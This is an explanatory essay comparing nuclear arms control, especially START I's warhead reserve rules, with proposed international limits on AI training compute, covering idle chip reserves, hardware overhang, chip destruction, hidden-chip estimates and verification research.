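A stored warhead has almost no civilian value, though a country can dilute the uranium in some warheads into reactor fuel. An idle chip, by contrast, could be earning money. Epoch AI notes that hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data center owned by the AI company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion. If such hardware loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it off wastes about $2 billion a year, not counting lost sales. By comparison, the U.S. Air Force expected to spend about $20 million in total to remove and store 50 Minuteman III missiles.

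Governments will therefore prefer rules that let chips do permitted work. But chips that are serving customers can switch to training sooner than powered-down chips can restart, so economic pressure favors the kind of reserve that can return to training fastest.

Civilian use also makes monitoring more intrusive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely tied that inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets. Nuclear weapons have more distinctive facilities.

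Large training clusters may be easier to monitor than AI in general. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, puts them between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is large and visible, but the same machines may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

### Chips age, but a finished model can be copied

American warheads stay in service for decades, but chips lose their importance much sooner if factories keep making better ones. Forethought estimates that in Plan A, the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. If countries put half the world's capacity in reserve in 2030, that reserve would make up about 0.5 percent of the total in 2033, and inspectors would have to worry mainly about the newer chips. If production were capped instead, the old reserve would matter for as long as the chips worked.

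A short violation can have more lasting results with chips than with warheads. A crew can undo the violation by taking an added warhead off a missile, but a training run produces a model file, and the owner can keep copies of it after inspectors shut the chips down.

In twelve days, a country that loads 50 warheads a month would add about 20, while a million chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Daley points out that discovering such a run after its owner has copied the model is informative but comes too late to be a warning. Daley therefore wants checks that work during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

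The harm depends on how long a lead in AI would last and what a country could do with it. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could neither destroy all the rival's weapons nor reliably block them. If Fearon is right, coming second would be less disastrous than it is in the 2 percent example. But leaders might still act if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

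### The debate over hardware overhang

Unlike a stored warhead, which does not become more powerful, a fixed stock of chips can do more each year because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. This is one part of *hardware overhang*, the fear that computing power builds up during a pause and that AI then jumps ahead when the pause ends.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang by how far leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and the rules let them. For a limit on training runs, a simple measure is

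overhang = largest run possible after the limit ends ÷ largest run allowed under it

If a limit of 10²⁴ operations ended, a country with a million chips could run them for 100 days and perform about 8.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The overhang, or the ratio of that total to the limit, would be about 8,600. If training methods had also become three times as efficient each year during a two-year pause, that run on the same chips would achieve what 7.8 × 10²⁸ operations would have achieved at the start of the pause.

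Some people have used overhang as an argument for developing AI quickly. They argue that if the most capable AI always needs most of the world's hardware, progress will be gradual, because no breakthrough can suddenly put thousands of copies to work.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects this argument. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might itself discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could cause the jump anyway. And if training a model takes more computing than running it, finishing the training frees hardware for many copies even without a pause.

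According to the same page, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware. That is a reason to doubt his commitment to the argument, but it does not show that it is wrong.

#### Evidence from other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) found no clear case. Land speed records came closest, but their jump did not last.

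A reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, as a possible case of overhang. The American fleet grew enormously after the treaty system collapsed. Heninger checked data on naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy but not for the other great powers. The data were poor, and some figures were apparently wrong by a factor of ten. In the discussion of the article, Heninger and another participant attributed naval growth mainly to the international situation, because the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

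The lack of precedents is only modest evidence about AI. In many fields, according to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, progress depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI progress may depend more on computing power, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause.

*Against argument from overhang risk* takes a past shortage of AI hardware as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sudden jump. A reader replied that chips would keep improving, and assumed three generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. That would give 4³ = 64 times as much computing for the same money. Nvidia's generations of graphics chips have come about two years apart, so the gain over three years would be about eightfold, which is still large.

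#### Less helpful, or harmful

Critics of a pause may argue that overhang makes it harmful, or only that overhang makes it less useful than it looks. These claims need different evidence, and *Against argument from overhang risk* separates them.

Suppose AI advances one step a year until a five-year pause. If progress then resumes at its old speed, AI stays five steps behind where it would have been. If AI instead catches up completely in the sixth year, it is never ahead of where it would have been without the pause, but people have one year to adapt to six years of change. Overhang makes the pause less useful in this case. A critic who calls the pause harmful would have to show that the dangers of the rush outweigh whatever people accomplished in the five years.

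Plan A makes the problem larger because it restricts software progress while letting hardware grow. Forethought calls the accumulated computing power "dry tinder" and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster.

| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
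|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Nobody has tested whether the fivefold rule would hold over such a wide range. The direction is more certain than the hours and days.

Forethought leans toward stopping hardware growth first and letting software advance slowly. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would struggle to remove valuable data centers once they were built. The drawbacks are that better software can leak to secret projects and that extra hardware may allow safer designs whose reasoning people can read. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agrees that a version that mainly limits computing would be easier to enforce.

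A production cap would prevent the part of the overhang that comes from new chips, but not the parts that come from chips already in reserve or from better algorithms.

### START I's rules in computing terms

START I made it harder for a country to put warheads back on downloaded missiles. Three of its rules have rough equivalents for chips, though published proposals cover them only in part.

| START I rule | Computing version | Origin of the computing version |
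|---|---|---|
| At most 1,250 warheads removed for credit | A ceiling on the chips a country may idle instead of giving up | Extrapolation from START I |
| Destruction of the old platform | Physical changes that stop a server from training models | Scher and Thiergart and 80,000 Hours; destroying the removed parts is an extrapolation |
| One loading for each base | Separate sites for restricted and unrestricted AI chips | Extrapolation; Scher and Thiergart separate AI chips from other computers |

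START I capped downloading at about a fifth of its overall warhead limit. Suppose an agreement allows a country one million working chips and it owns five million. A similar cap on idle chips would let it keep 200,000 in reserve, and it would have to destroy or give up the other 3.8 million. If it then broke out of the agreement, it would have 1.2 million chips instead of the five million it would have without the cap, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would take 96 days instead of 23.

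The ceiling does much less to constrain smaller training runs. The million working chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 12 days without any reserve chips. A missile loaded within START I's limits posed no breakout problem until someone added warheads, but an owner can switch a working chip from permitted use to banned training. A ceiling on idle chips is therefore useful only if the agreement also controls the working ones.

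Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop "inference-only retrofit kits", which would limit existing servers to running finished models. Scher and Thiergart have suggested chips that are physically bad at training. Either physical restriction would probably take longer to reverse than a software setting.

A well-protected lock might achieve something similar. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that accept new rules only if all, or a large share, of the participating states sign the update. A country with its own factories could still leave the agreement by making chips without the lock, but this would be gradual and give others time to react. START I's platform rule created a similar delay. With chips, the delay disappears if a government can break the locks on those it already has.

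Experience with START I suggests that the agreement should define exactly which parts an owner must destroy and have inspectors watch the destruction, since START I provided for neither. Even with both rules, a country that destroyed its fast cables and switches could buy more unless the agreement controlled the supply, because they are ordinary commercial goods. A missile platform, by contrast, fits one type of missile and has no other buyers.

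Under START I, a three-warhead missile at a single-warhead base was proof of cheating. Keeping idle chips at a separate site from working ones would give inspectors a similar advantage. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in use, drawing about 10 megawatts, and 10,000 switched off. If the operator secretly starts 1,000 of the idle chips, the site's power use rises by about 10 percent, which the operator could blame on heavier permitted work. An extra megawatt is hard to explain at a site where every chip is supposed to be off.

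As an alternative, Scher and Thiergart describe unplugging selected chips while the rest of a data center keeps running, with cameras or inspectors to confirm that those chips are unplugged. That would save the cost of moving chips, but inspectors would usually need access to the inside of the building.

### Whether to destroy the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler deal in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can monitor a working chip for years. Greenblatt concedes that a well-run broader agreement would probably be better, since it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business.

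Chips should also be easier to destroy under inspection than warheads, whose designs are secret. Chips are mass-produced commercial goods, so inspectors could test a sample before a machine shredded the rest. As with warheads, destroying them would have little lasting effect if factories could quickly make replacements.

Critics object that even old chips can do useful civilian work. They also question whether each country would know how many chips the other had. Supporters expect intelligence agencies to estimate the total to within about 5 percent, but two published estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 percent.

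A small error matters more as the cuts get deeper. If a country hides a share *h* of its chips and destroys a share *d* of the rest, the share it keeps is

h + (1 − h) × (1 − d)

If one side hides 5 percent of its chips and destroys 90 percent of those the other side knows about, it keeps 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 percent. That is 45 percent more than the intended 10 percent.

| Share of known chips destroyed | Left if none are hidden | Left if 1.5% are hidden | Left if 5% are hidden |
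|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% |

After a 99 percent cut, a country that had hidden 5 percent of its chips would have about six times as many as an honest rival that started with the same number.

Both hidden shares are plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that governments could locate 98.5 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal, assuming competent American enforcement.

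Plan A keeps the chips but puts them within a rival's reach. The United States would build data centers in Mongolia, and China would build them in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular "continue" messages from the other. If one country cheated, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centers.

Forethought doubts that governments would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but here a country that holds back lets the cheater continue. A country that attacks the cheater's data centers can expect to lose its own in return, and the cheater may already have copied its new model elsewhere.

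Plan A also has a version of the nuclear hedge. Countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", outside the threat of destruction, in proportion to what they had before the deal. The United States would hold 80 percent of these chips, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. If both lost everything except their cold storage, China would have a tenth as much. China would therefore have a strong reason not to respond to American cheating as the plan requires.

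Destroying chips at the start would spare governments from having to make that decision in a crisis. But they would have to accept the economic loss before anyone had cheated, and trust their count of the other side's chips.

### Baker's study and later work on verification

Baker (2023) was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which reviewed agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures, but weaker earlier systems did fail. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which at the time concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared.

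Baker concluded that verifying limits on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements. This would first require engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments to set up a limited system that they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach with missiles, inspecting intermediate-range ones before long-range ones.

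This record is encouraging about detecting violations, but detection does not solve the problem of reserves. Baker counts START I and New START as successes, and both let countries store the warheads they removed. Similarly, if an AI agreement let countries keep idle chips, inspectors could detect every banned training run and each country could still be ready to start one on the day the agreement ended.

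Baker relied mainly on security features built into chips. The later proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make an agreement less dependent on any single safeguard by adding other methods, including inspectors, cameras, outside measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating declared work to check the results.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, much as early nuclear inspections missed undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. A country could divide a million hidden chips among 1,000 of the mid-sized sites. As algorithms improve, smaller sites become capable of dangerous work, so inspectors will have to find sites that are harder to see.

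Researchers also disagree about whether checks can protect secrets. Baker thought that privacy-preserving checks could reduce fears of spying to a level that states had accepted in nuclear agreements. Daley thinks it is unproven that such checks would work against a hostile government. Even summary records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, and better analysis would reveal more. A country that feared this would share less, and its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access.

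Daley compares this with the nuclear test talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more optimistic about some agreements and expects research done now to reduce their cost and security risks. But detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons would face severe political barriers.
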